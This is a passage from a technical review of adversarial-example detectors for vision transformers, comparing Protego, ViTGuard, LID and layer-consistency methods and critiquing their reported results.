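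| Attack | Accuracy | Overlap, attention distance | Overlap, layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, c = 0.0001 | 24.86% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 51.36% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 0.003 | 20.47% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 11.36% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 6.50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.031 | 8.94% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.062 | 10.62% | 0.85 | 0.93 |

When the overlap (BC) is 0.99, a detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most √(1 − BC²), or 0.14, whatever threshold it uses. At an FPR of 5%, it would catch at most 19% of attacked images. If both histograms were normal curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.99 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.58, and an overlap of 0.85 to about 0.79.

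The measures tracked the size of the perturbation, not whether it fooled the model. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.01 fooled the model more often than FGSM with a budget of 0.062, but was much harder to detect. The 0.85 overlap is also a favourable figure, because Lemarchant and colleagues picked the head after looking at the results. Across all heads, the overlap for that attack was 0.97. In the other four models, even the chosen head had an overlap of 0.96 or more.

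CW was as hard to detect as the three smallest PGD attacks, probably because it also changes the image very little. Under CW, the correct class was no longer the model's top prediction for most images, but it stayed in the top five for 94.68% of them.

Lemarchant and colleagues call the input and output measures promising in their abstract, but their detailed results are less encouraging. The frequency ratio changed only under the two FGSM attacks, moving towards 1, which they interpret as extra energy in the low frequencies. That is right only if the ratio started above 1, since a rise towards 1 would mean extra energy in the high frequencies. Entropy was near zero in the plain ViTs with or without an attack, because these models give one class almost all the probability. It was around 2 in the T2T-ViTs and shifted under attack, but using it alone would produce many false positives.

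Their PGD attack takes 40 steps of 0.025, although its largest budget is only 0.01. Each step overshoots the allowed range, and the projection pulls the pixel value back to the limit. The attack can therefore only move each value to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the gradient. Smaller steps would probably have lowered accuracy further, since AutoAttack at the same budget reduced the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 to 0.0%.

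This flaw doesn't explain the internal measures' poor results. The perturbations were already as large as the budget allowed at almost every pixel, yet the attention distances hardly changed.

### A trace can exist and still be hard to see

Lemarchant and colleagues found consistent changes when they averaged over many images. Attacks made some heads attend to more distant parts of the image and others to nearer parts, especially in the early blocks, and these shifts grew with the perturbation. MLP outputs changed most around the seventh block. But these changes were small compared with the ordinary differences between images.

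Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, avoided this problem by comparing each image with its own altered version. Let zₖ be the activations after layer k, with Dₖ entries. The change at that layer, and its growth from one layer to the next, are:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. They measured how much the change grew under harmless transformations and used this to set an upper bound for each pair of consecutive layers. They then checked how often an attack exceeded the bound for at least one pair.

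Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked pairs exceeded it at least once, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed pairs. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of an attacked pair's total growth.

Attacks change how activations develop through a network, often abruptly. But this test uses the clean image as a reference, while the overlaps above describe detection without one. Most of the difficulty in detection comes from lacking that reference, so a detector needs some way to estimate what the activations should have been.

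### Older detectors: density, uncertainty and dimension

The first detectors to use internal activations compared a new image with stored or learned knowledge of clean ones. Feinman and colleagues proposed two signals in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). The first, kernel density estimation, measures how close the image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of clean examples. An attacked image should sit in a sparser region. The second, Bayesian uncertainty, suits networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The detector runs the same image several times with different units off and flags it if the results vary widely. According to Wu and colleagues, this second signal can catch examples that kernel density misses.

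Ma and colleagues introduced a third signal in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data spreads in around a given point. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in increasing order, the usual estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹

Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie in regions of high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The LID estimate uses the distances from an example to its nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional region these distances are nearly equal, so the logarithms of their ratios are close to zero and the estimate is large. The detector is a simple classifier trained on LID estimates from several layers.

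All of these signals reduce many activations to a few numbers that someone chose in advance. Protego instead learns during training which information in the activations to use.

### How Protego works

Wu and colleagues pass clean images and their attacked versions through a pre-trained ViT and extract features from the last block or another chosen block. They flatten the features into one long vector, f, and train a single linear layer to output 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones:

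Detector(f) = Linear(reshape(f, [1, m × n]))

The layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant, with no activation function. Training uses cross-entropy loss and gradient descent with momentum.

The paper is unclear about which tokens the detector takes as input. The text describes the output for the first token, which would be 768 numbers for a ViT-B, but the formula flattens an m × n matrix. If that matrix contains every token, the input for ViT-B/16 with the paper's 384 × 384 images would be 577 × 768 = 443,136 numbers.

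The tests used ImageNet's validation images and the same six attacks, at the same settings, as the accuracy measurements on the undefended models. The AUCs were:

| Attack | Protego, ViT-B/16 | Protego, ViT-B/32 | Protego, DeiT-Tiny | LID, ViT-B/16 | LID, ViT-B/32 | LID, DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9976 | 0.9671 | 1 | 0.8314 | 0.7468 | 0.8101 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.9971 | 1 | 0.9011 | 0.8902 | 0.8902 |
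| BIM | 0.9895 | 0.9245 | 0.9997 | 0.8802 | 0.7012 | 0.8793 |
| CW | 0.9791 | 0.9552 | 0.9988 | 0.6537 | 0.6310 | 0.7146 |
| MIM | 0.9912 | 0.9812 | 0.9897 | 0.6998 | 0.6481 | 0.7023 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.9942 | 0.9311 | 0.9502 | 0.6861 | 0.6243 | 0.6798 |

Protego beats LID in every comparison, often by 0.2 or more.

### Problems with the Protego results

According to the abstract, the AUCs for all six attacks exceed 0.95, but two of the 18 AUCs in the table are lower (ViT-B/32 scores 0.9245 on BIM and 0.9311 on Patch-Fool). The error is small because both scores are still good, but other problems affect the meaning of the whole table.

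The text describes a comparison with LID and with feature squeezing, a method that checks whether simplifying the image changes the prediction, but the table includes only LID. LID does unusually badly, with an AUC of 0.70 against MIM on ViT-B/16. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.91 for LID against the same attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with half the budget. The two tests differ in data and setup, so LID may suit these ViTs poorly, or it may have needed better tuning.

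The reported perturbation sizes are a bigger concern. The L∞ distances are impossible on a 0-to-1 scale, and they don't change with the budget. On ViT-B/16, the average is 2.0624 for PGD and 2.0622 for MIM, although MIM's stated budget is half as large. Patch-Fool, which may change its patch by any amount, averages just 0.10.

Attacking the images after normalisation is one mistake that would produce similar distances for PGD and MIM. The standard ImageNet normalisation rescales pixel values to between about −2.1 and 2.6. If the attack code then clips its output to between 0 and 1, the darkest pixels move by about 2.1 whatever the attack budget. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but if it did, the attacked images would have lost most of the detail in their darker areas, and a linear layer could easily recognise them.

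It is also uncertain what the detector receives at test time. One equation defines the distinguishing features as the difference between the attacked image's features and the clean image's:

features_noise = D_adv(x) − D_clean(x)

Wu and colleagues list this subtraction as a limitation of the method and say it often can't be applied. A deployed detector has no clean copy to subtract. If the tests used the difference, they were closer to Yun and colleagues' paired comparison than to real detection, and a clean image compared with itself would give exactly zero.

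The paper mentions a training set but doesn't explain how it divides images or attacks between training and testing. The detector's linear layer may have 443,136 inputs, while ImageNet's 50,000 validation images give at most 100,000 clean and attacked examples for one attack. With more inputs than examples, a linear layer can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on its training images wouldn't show that it can detect attacks on new images. The paper also states that Protego withstands adaptive attacks and attacks it has not encountered, but it reports no experiment with adaptive attacks and doesn't identify the attacks used in training.

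### How both results can be right

Both papers' results could be correct, since much of the gap could come from the size of the attacks. Protego's main budget of 0.0625 is more than six times the largest PGD budget in the earlier study. It is about equal to that study's largest FGSM budget, at which one attention head did begin to separate the images. Lemarchant and colleagues also used a CW constant of 0.0001, compared with Protego's 1, so their attack put far more emphasis on keeping the image unchanged.

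In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that larger perturbations were easier to detect. They tested a detector on images designed to make vision-language models follow harmful instructions. Its accuracy rose from 86.82% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 92.41% at 32/255, 94.83% at 64/255 and 98.20% with no limit. These budgets are larger than most in the ViT papers.

The learned readout could account for much of the rest, because many signals that are nearly useless individually can be powerful together. If the signals are statistically independent, their overlaps multiply, so two hundred signals with an overlap of 0.99 each would have a combined overlap of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. For normal curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.998, the same as Protego's score against PGD on ViT-B/16.

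Real features are correlated, so it would take more than 200 of them, but a ViT-B has 768 in the CLS vector alone. A linear layer can also use the direction of each change, giving positive weight to features that rise under attack and negative weight to those that fall. The attention summary loses this information because it adds up absolute differences. A trained layer could exploit the small but consistent shifts in individual heads.

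The layer could also learn to recognise particular attacks. PGD with a fixed budget, step count and step size leaves a characteristic noise pattern. A detector trained and tested on that pattern can score very well without learning anything general about adversarial examples. The results in Protego's table don't rule this out.

A high score from internal features also does not prove that the useful trace arises inside the network. FeatureLens calculates 51 statistics from the image, most of them describing its frequencies and edge directions, and gives them to a small classifier without using any activations from the classifier under attack. Its best version detected PGD with 99.85% accuracy when training and testing used the same attack. The encoder in Protego may therefore mostly be passing along noise that was already detectable in the pixels.

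Protego's CW results also suggest that it responds to noise. CW succeeded on only 33% of images with ViT-B/16, but the AUC was 0.979. The paper doesn't mention leaving failed attacks out of the test. If they were included, the ViT still classified most of the images ranked as suspicious correctly or had misclassified them before the attack. That would agree with Lemarchant and colleagues, whose measures also reacted to the size of the perturbation rather than its effect. An operator might be happy to reject such images because somebody has tampered with them, but a detector that responds to noise is of little use against an attacker who can succeed with less of it.

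### Detecting attacks from attribution maps

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the predicted class. It could help with detection because it reflects the model's decision, whereas raw attention shows only where information came from. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM, a method that weights a model's internal features by the gradient of the class score. They observed that clean and attacked images produced different maps on a ViT, and built a detector around this "attention deviation".

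Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative contributions that most such methods discard. For every patch, their method combines the attention from the CLS token, the patch's value vector and the gradient of the class score, then sums the result over heads and over the last two thirds of the blocks. A positive total Mᵢ means that patch i supports the class, and a negative one means that it counts against it. They summarise the map in one ratio:

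PNR = Σᵢ max(Mᵢ, 0) / (Σᵢ max(−Mᵢ, 0) + a small constant)

They tested it on photographs from the VOC 2012 dataset that contained at least two kinds of object. Attacks raised the ratio by an average of 0.57 for PGD, 0.79 for CW and 0.46 for MI-FGSM (another name for MIM), with AUCs of 0.781, 0.842 and 0.764 respectively. CW was the easiest of the three to detect, but it was among the hardest in Lemarchant and colleagues' study, so attribution may pick up something that attention distance misses.

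These AUCs are hard to interpret, however, because the score is an image's ratio minus the ratio for its clean version. Every clean image therefore scores exactly zero, and the paper doesn't explain how a deployed detector would get the clean version's ratio. Su and Luo acknowledge that they haven't compared the method with dedicated detectors or tested it against adaptive attackers.

### Attacks outside the training set

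A trained detector is of limited use if it works only on the attacks in its training data. Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on one attack could detect others. One of their comparison methods, HSGL, records which ReLU units inside the classifier are active and looks for unusual patterns. Its accuracy was 98% to 99% when it was trained and tested on the same attack. On different attacks, its average accuracy fell to between 84% and 86%, and its AUC fell by a similar amount.

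FeatureLens itself did better. After training on PGD, one version detected CW with only 91.60% accuracy but an AUC of 99.80%. It still ranked nearly every attacked image above nearly every clean one, but the threshold it had learned on PGD didn't suit CW. A better threshold could fix this if the operator had a way to find it. HSGL's loss was more serious because the ranking itself got worse.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also tested detectors on CW examples, after training them on FGSM and PGD examples made for a ResNet-18, a small CNN. The paper's own method caught all of the CW examples, but one established method caught only 51%. When the test examples came from a different network, that method caught 17%.

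Other recent detectors lose less performance on new attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses an auxiliary network to break a vision-language model's activations down into a small number of active features, then looks for those related to attacks. It reports an F1 score of 95.2 on familiar attacks and 89.7 on new ones. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged images that were attacked. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a detector trained only on PGD kept much of its ability to detect CW, AutoAttack and other attacks.

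How well a detector generalises depends heavily on how much the new attack differs from those it was trained on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a detector on images of faces, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. After training on FGSM alone, the detector was at least 98% accurate on six other attacks, but all six build on FGSM's idea of following the sign of the gradient. On TIPIM, an attack designed for face recognition, accuracy was 94.47%, and the average F1 score for the clean and attacked classes was 84.39%. F1 is more informative here because accuracy mostly reflects the class with more images.

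The drop can be much larger with attacks of a completely different type. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LID had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98 on eight attacks against ImageNet images, but between 0.51 and 0.70 on four attacks against face recognition, which included printed stickers, glasses and masks. A detector called EPSAD scored above 0.99 on the ImageNet attacks but only 0.15 on Diff-PGD, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to make its changes look natural. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one.

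Wang and colleagues train their detector on synthetic noise. They fit a normal distribution to the noise that FGSM produces, then randomly shift its mean and covariance in every training batch. They restrict the sampled noise to small areas of fine detail, where generative attacks tend to alter the image, and add it to half of the clean images. They then train an ordinary CNN to distinguish the noisy images from the clean ones.

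The detector's AUC was at least 0.98 on the eight ImageNet attacks, and between 0.92 and 0.99 on five attacks that used generative models. When the training noise was not restricted to fine detail, the AUC on one diffusion-based attack fell from 0.92 to 0.52. These results suggest that variety in the training noise matters more than having many named attacks. However, the detector reads pixels, so the result may not carry over to one that reads a ViT's activations.

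### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single study could settle most of the disagreement between Protego and the earlier work. It would attack one model, such as ViT-S/16, with PGD at budgets from 0.001 to 0.0625, using steps small enough for each budget. On the same images, it would calculate the attention distances and train a Protego-style linear layer, with separate images for training and testing and no access to clean copies.

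If the linear layer still had a high AUC at a budget of 0.01, where the attention distances overlap almost completely, the learned readout would be the main reason for Protego's success. If its AUC fell towards 0.6, the larger budget would be the reason. Leaving one type of attack out of training at a time would show how much of the score depends on recognising familiar noise. The attacks left out should include CW and a patch attack as well as close relatives of PGD.

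The study would also need two controls. The first is random noise of the same size as each attack, which rarely changes a ViT's prediction. A detector that flags this noise as often as it flags attacks is responding to noise in general. The second is another linear layer, trained on simple image statistics like those in FeatureLens. The layer trained on the ViT's activations would have to do clearly better than this one to provide good evidence that the network's internal state adds something the pixels don't already show.

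## Can a detector work without being trained on attacks?

A detector can train on clean images alone and flag whatever departs from them, so that it doesn't depend on familiar attacks. It still has to estimate what the model's activations would have been without an attack. ViTGuard does this by rebuilding part of the image, while the layer-inconsistency method of Yun and colleagues works backwards from the classifier's last layer to its earlier ones.

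### How ViTGuard works

Sun and colleagues first train a masked autoencoder (MAE) on clean images from the classifier's own dataset. When a new image arrives, ViTGuard cuts it into 196 patches, hides 98 of them at random and gives the other 98 to the MAE. The MAE's encoder, a 12-block transformer, processes the visible patches, and an 8-block decoder fills in the hidden ones. The rebuilt image x′ keeps the visible patches unchanged:

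x′ = x ⊙ m + MAE(x ⊙ m)

Here m is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, ⊙ multiplies patch by patch, and the MAE term supplies only the hidden patches.

Because the MAE has learned only from clean images, the patches it fills in should carry little of the attacker's pattern. An L∞ attack spreads its effect over the whole image, so replacing half of the patches removes about half of that effect, to first order. A clean image has no attack to remove, so the original and reconstructed versions should differ only by the MAE's reconstruction errors.

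ViTGuard then runs both versions through the ViT and compares them after a chosen block l. One detector compares the CLS rows of the attention rollout matrices, and the other compares the CLS vectors:

d_attn(x, x′) = ‖attnₗ(x) − attnₗ(x′)‖₂

d_cls(x, x′) = ‖clsₗ(x) − clsₗ(x′)‖₂

Each detector flags the image if its distance is above a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only clean images. For an FPR of 5%, the threshold is the distance that 5% of them exceed.

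A joint detector flags the image if either distance is too large. This catches attacks that disturb only one of the two signals, but it also includes the false alarms from both detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, the joint detector wrongly flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Keeping the joint false positive rate at 1% therefore usually requires higher thresholds for the individual detectors.

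### Results on nine attacks

Sun and colleagues tested both detectors on ViT-Base models with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches, using the nine attacks that had reduced the undefended models' accuracy. For 16-pixel patches, the AUCs were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, attention | CIFAR-10, CLS | CIFAR-100, attention | CIFAR-100, CLS | Tiny-ImageNet, attention | Tiny-ImageNet, CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
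| FGSM | 1.0000 | 0.9927 | 0.9999 | 0.9933 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| PGD | 0.9956 | 0.9844 | 0.9920 | 0.9794 | 0.9954 | 0.9999 |
| APGD | 0.9999 | 0.9926 | 0.9996 | 0.9901 | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| CW | 0.9215 | 0.9906 | 0.9694 | 0.9956 | 0.9421 | 0.9892 |
| SGM | 0.9935 | 0.9917 | 0.9939 | 0.9801 | 0.9085 | 0.9627 |
| SE | 0.9996 | 0.9946 | 0.9926 | 0.9788 | 0.9518 | 0.9902 |
| TR | 0.9976 | 0.9872 | 0.9957 | 0.9909 | 0.9634 | 0.9934 |
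| Patch-Fool | 0.9997 | 0.9940 | 0.9998 | 0.9904 | 0.9941 | 0.7795 |
| Attention-Fool | 0.9998 | 0.9954 | 0.9994 | 0.9895 | 0.9920 | 0.7574 |

Across both patch sizes, 92 of the 108 AUCs are at least 0.95. Thirteen of the 16 lower AUCs are on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the L∞ attacks there used twice the perturbation budget. On that dataset, the CLS detector did badly against both patch attacks, while the attention detector detected them almost perfectly. The lowest AUC, 0.7548, was the CLS detector's score against SGM on the model with 32-pixel patches.

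The joint detector's TPRs on Tiny-ImageNet reveal weaknesses that the AUCs partly hide:

| Attack | 16-pixel patches, 1% FPR | 16-pixel patches, 5% FPR | 32-pixel patches, 1% FPR | 32-pixel patches, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CW | 86.7% | 96.4% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| Patch-Fool | 93.4% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| TR | 88.2% | 98.9% | 50.7% | 87.4% |
| SE | 83.6% | 98.0% | 44.0% | 80.6% |
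| SGM | 43.2% | 86.8% | 12.9% | 46.2% |

SGM, SE and TR are transfer attacks, which need no access to the ViT or the detector. SGM cut the accuracy of the ViT with 32-pixel patches from 84.74% to 37.69%. At an FPR of 1%, the joint detector missed 87.1% of the successful attacks, which was ViTGuard's worst result. About 41% of all test images would therefore have received a wrong label without being flagged.

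The CW results may slightly overstate the detector's performance. Sun and colleagues set the attack's confidence parameter to 50, so the attack aimed for the wrong class to lead by 50 logit units, although it had only 30 steps. A version that stopped just past the class boundary would probably change the CLS vector less and be harder to detect.

### Other types of transformer

On two other transformers, both tested on Tiny-ImageNet, the CLS detector did much better than the attention detector:

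| Model and detector | PGD | CW | SGM | Patch-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, attention | 0.9728 | 0.8723 | 0.8449 | 0.8961 |
| DeiT, CLS | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9901 | 0.9981 |
| CaiT, attention | 0.7899 | 0.7230 | 0.7093 | 0.6873 |
| CaiT, CLS | 0.9996 | 1.0000 | 0.9806 | 0.9010 |

CaiT adds its CLS token only in its last few layers, after the self-attention layers. The attention detector was designed to use a CLS row, but the last self-attention layer, which it reads, doesn't have one. That probably explains much of the detector's poor performance on CaiT.

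The DeiT results also cast doubt on Sun and colleagues' explanation that the attention detector is better at catching patch attacks because those attacks manipulate attention. On DeiT, the CLS detector was better at catching Patch-Fool, scoring 0.9981 to the attention detector's 0.8961. The layer a detector uses may matter as much as the signal. The CLS detector used the CLS vector at the classification head in DeiT, but the vector after the second of 12 blocks in the ordinary ViT on Tiny-ImageNet.

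### What the internal signals add

Any detector that rebuilds the image could compare the pixels or the class probabilities of the two versions and ignore the ViT's internal signals. Sun and colleagues tested this on Tiny-ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, keeping the same MAE and changing only what the detector compared. The last column is a separate baseline that compares class probabilities in the same way but rebuilds the image with a generative adversarial network (GAN):

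| Attack | Attention | CLS | Pixel error | Class probabilities | Class probabilities, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.8994 | 0.8895 | 0.9853 |
| CW | 0.9421 | 0.9892 | 0.6267 | 0.9460 | 0.9919 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.9941 | 0.7795 | 0.6678 | 0.8282 | 0.9710 |
| SGM | 0.9085 | 0.9627 | 0.8763 | 0.7242 | 0.9058 |
| TR | 0.9634 | 0.9934 | 0.9254 | 0.8432 | 0.9682 |

With the same MAE, at least one of the two internal signals, attention and the CLS vector, beat both class probabilities and pixel error on every attack. The average AUC was 0.96 for attention, 0.94 for the CLS vector, 0.85 for class probabilities and 0.80 for pixel error. This is better evidence for internal signals than Protego provides, because only the signal varies. However, class probabilities slightly outperformed attention on CW and clearly outperformed the CLS vector on Patch-Fool.

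The GAN results suggest that ViTGuard's advantage does not come from the MAE. When both systems compared class probabilities, the GAN's AUC was 0.05 to 0.18 higher. One reason may be that the GAN restores the whole image, while the MAE rebuilds only half of it for most attacks. On CW, the GAN baseline scored slightly higher than ViTGuard's CLS detector. With 32-pixel patches, it also beat both ViTGuard detectors on the two patch attacks, scoring 0.967 on Patch-Fool against 0.931 for the better ViTGuard detector. An obvious next experiment would combine the GAN's reconstruction with ViTGuard's internal distances.

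Another baseline, MSCN, is a detector trained on statistics that compare each pixel with its surroundings. Its training data includes examples of the same attack used to test it. It scored 0.976 against PGD on CIFAR-10, but only 0.786 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the CLS detector scored 0.9999 without training on PGD. On patch attacks, MSCN did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.56. Feature squeezing scored between 0.55 and 0.97 across the datasets. On these tests, the ViT's activations contain useful evidence that simple pixel statistics don't capture.

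Some of the baseline figures appear to contain copying errors. For the model with 32-pixel patches, two baselines, MSCN and a denoising autoencoder, each have the same AUC on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, to four decimal places, for eight of the nine attacks. This doesn't affect ViTGuard's scores, but it makes that part of the comparison less reliable.

### Which patches to hide

The choice of which patches to mask affects the attention detector most. Sun and colleagues compared random masking with hiding only the main object or only the background. Against PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, the attention detector's AUC was 0.995 with random masking, 0.974 with the background hidden and 0.855 with the object hidden. Random masking leaves parts of both the object and the background visible, whereas with the whole object hidden, the MAE has to reconstruct it from the background alone.

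They also tried hiding a quarter, half or three quarters of the patches. Hiding more patches removes more of the attack but also increases the MAE's own errors. The CLS detector's AUC barely changed, and for SGM it stayed between 0.957 and 0.963. The attention detector's AUC for SGM was about 0.91 with a quarter or half hidden but fell to 0.82 with three quarters hidden.

The published code gives the default setting an advantage in these comparisons. The paper describes a single reconstruction for attacks that cover the whole image, but the main test script, *ViTGuard / detection / run / detection.py*, uses two. The scripts for the masking experiments average the distances from two random masks at the default masking ratio of one half, but use a single mask for the other ratios and for masks that follow the object. If the published scores come from this code, averaging may explain some of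 the default's apparent lead.

### Attack-free training, but not an attack-free setup

ViTGuard trains its MAE and sets its thresholds without attacked images, but it uses an attack to choose the layer for its detectors. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues run FGSM on a validation set and pick the layer where the attention detector has the highest AUC. Both detectors then use that layer against every attack. Sun and colleagues selected the last block for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second block for Tiny-ImageNet.

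FGSM is cheap to run, and choosing one of 12 layers reveals far less about attacks than training a detector on thousands of attacked images. The bigger problem is that FGSM is a poor guide to the best layer. On Tiny-ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, Sun and colleagues found that every layer did about equally well against FGSM, so the selection may depend on tiny differences. Other attacks were more sensitive to the choice:

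- **CW:** both detectors generally did better in early layers, and best in the second.
- **Patch-Fool:** the attention detector was close to perfect in every layer except the first, and always beat the CLS detector.
- **SGM:** the attention detector did better in layers two to ten.

No layer was best for every attack. An operator who wanted to set up the detector without using any attacks could choose a layer in advance, but would have to accept that layer's weaknesses.

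The CLS detector uses the CLS vector from the second block, which also weakens the usual explanation of why the detector works. Sun and colleagues argue that the vector is informative because the classifier's decision depends on it, but after two blocks it still has ten more to pass through and probably contains little information about the final class. The detector may mostly respond to noise in the patches, which would fit its near-perfect scores against attacks that alter every patch and its poor scores against attacks that alter only four.

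### Why the MAE runs twice for patch attacks

ViTGuard's tests also run the MAE twice for the patch attacks, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, so that it rebuilds every patch. For the other seven attacks, the paper describes rebuilding only half of the image.

The second pass makes sense for an attack confined to four of the 196 patches. A random half-mask hides two of the four on average, but there is a 6% chance that it hides none:

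(98 × 97 × 96 × 95) / (196 × 195 × 194 × 193) ≈ 0.06

In that case, the whole attack remains in the rebuilt image. An attack spread over every patch always loses about half of its perturbation. But a deployed detector has no information about the kind of attack, so it can't use this difference to set the number of passes.

Sun and colleagues reply that the difference was meant only to save computing time and doesn't make the method depend on the attack type. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, they ran the MAE twice for all seven whole-image attacks. For each attack, the AUC of the better detector rose by 0.0001 to 0.007. The weaker detector's AUC sometimes rose more. On CW, for example, the attention detector's AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.990.

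The reply shows that a fixed setup could work, since an operator could run the MAE twice on every image. Results from that setup on Tiny-ImageNet, where the detectors struggled most, would have made the reply stronger. The paper also doesn't report patch-attack scores for a single pass, so it is unclear how much the second pass helps.

### Running time

According to Sun and colleagues' code documentation, the MAE takes 2.4 milliseconds per image on an A100 GPU, and the ViT takes 0.2. ViTGuard also runs the ViT again on the rebuilt image, so each image takes about 2.8 milliseconds in total, 14 times as long as with the ViT alone. With two MAE passes, it would take about 5.2 milliseconds, or 26 times as long.

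The MAE's measured time is 12 times the ViT's, but better code might reduce it. The MAE's encoder processes half as many patches as the ViT, and its decoder has eight blocks, compared with the ViT's 12. Even if the decoder's layers were as wide as the ViT's, the MAE would need only about 1.2 times as much computation as the ViT.

Training takes longer, but it is done only once. On Tiny-ImageNet, the MAE trained for 500 epochs of 660 seconds each, or about 92 hours. Fitting the ViT's new classification head took about 3.5 hours. Starting from an MAE trained on another dataset can reduce the amount of clean data needed. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their Tiny-ImageNet MAE on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. The joint detector then caught nearly all FGSM, APGD and Patch-Fool attacks at an FPR of 5%, though it needed more data to detect other attacks.

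### Masking suspicious patches with ARMRO

If an attack draws the model's attention to a few patches, a defence could remove those patches and keep the rest of the image. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, studied attacks that alter 1% to 3% of the image and found that the altered patches were active in only a few layers. Their defence, ARMRO, looks for patches that receive unusually high attention in those layers, covers them with the image's average value, and classifies the result. It detected more than 95% of adversarial patches.

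ARMRO reads internal signals, but it alters the image instead of rejecting it, so it belongs with the input transformations. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fewer than 1% of patch attacks got past ViTGuard's joint detector at a false positive rate of 1%, while between 3.9% and 9.8% succeeded against ARMRO. ARMRO had the harder task, because it had to recover the correct label from the masked image, whereas ViTGuard only had to flag the attack. A user who needs an answer for every image may still prefer ARMRO.

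Sun and colleagues configured ARMRO to mask five patches, enough to cover the four that the attacks altered in the model with 16-pixel patches. If an attack altered more than five, some would remain unmasked. Attackers can also exploit the defence's reliance on high attention. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) designed extra patches that draw this kind of defence towards the wrong part of the image.

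### Recovering earlier layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues avoid rebuilding the image by checking whether the classifier's own layers agree with each other. They train small networks on clean images to work backwards from the last layer's activations, z_L, to those of earlier layers. If R_k is the network that recovers layer k, its error on a new image is:

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

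On clean images, the errors tend to be similar across layers. Several attacks produce one or a few much larger errors. The recovery test turns the n errors into a score:

RT(x) = [log n − H(σ(e))] · log((1/n) Σₖ eₖ)

Here σ is the softmax, and H is the entropy of its output. The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and close to log n when one is much larger than the rest. The second factor grows with the average error.

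The first factor reflects the method's main idea, that attacks cause a few large shifts between layers. But removing it lowered the average AUC over five attacks by only about 0.01, while removing the second lowered it by 0.10. The total disagreement between layers therefore matters much more than whether it is concentrated in a few of them.

### Comparing output change with feature drift

The recovery test can't check the output layer because there is no later layer to recover it from. Yun and colleagues therefore add a second test that slightly alters the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the internal features. The detector learns these alterations, W₁ to W_G, from clean images, with G usually between one and six. Training encourages them to change the features while keeping the predictions on clean images stable.

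For each alteration g, let Δz_g be the average squared change in the selected layers. Let Δℓ_g be the squared distance between the altered image's class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for the others. The output test score is:

LT(x) = (1/G) Σ_g [log(H(p(x)) · Δℓ_g + a) − log(Δz_g + a)]

Here p(x) denotes the original class probabilities, H(p(x)) is their entropy, and a is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. The score is high when a small drift in the features comes with a large change in the prediction.

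All three parts of this score contribute, but their importance depends on the attack. Removing the entropy term lowered the AUC from 0.986 to 0.594 against PGD and from 0.996 to 0.571 against AutoAttack. Removing the feature-drift term, however, raised the AUC against CW from 0.971 to 0.993.

The combined score, RLT, first ranks each of the two scores against those of clean images and converts the rank to a position on a standard normal curve. An RT score higher than 97.7% of clean scores becomes about 2, for example. RLT then adds the squares of the two converted scores:

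RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)²

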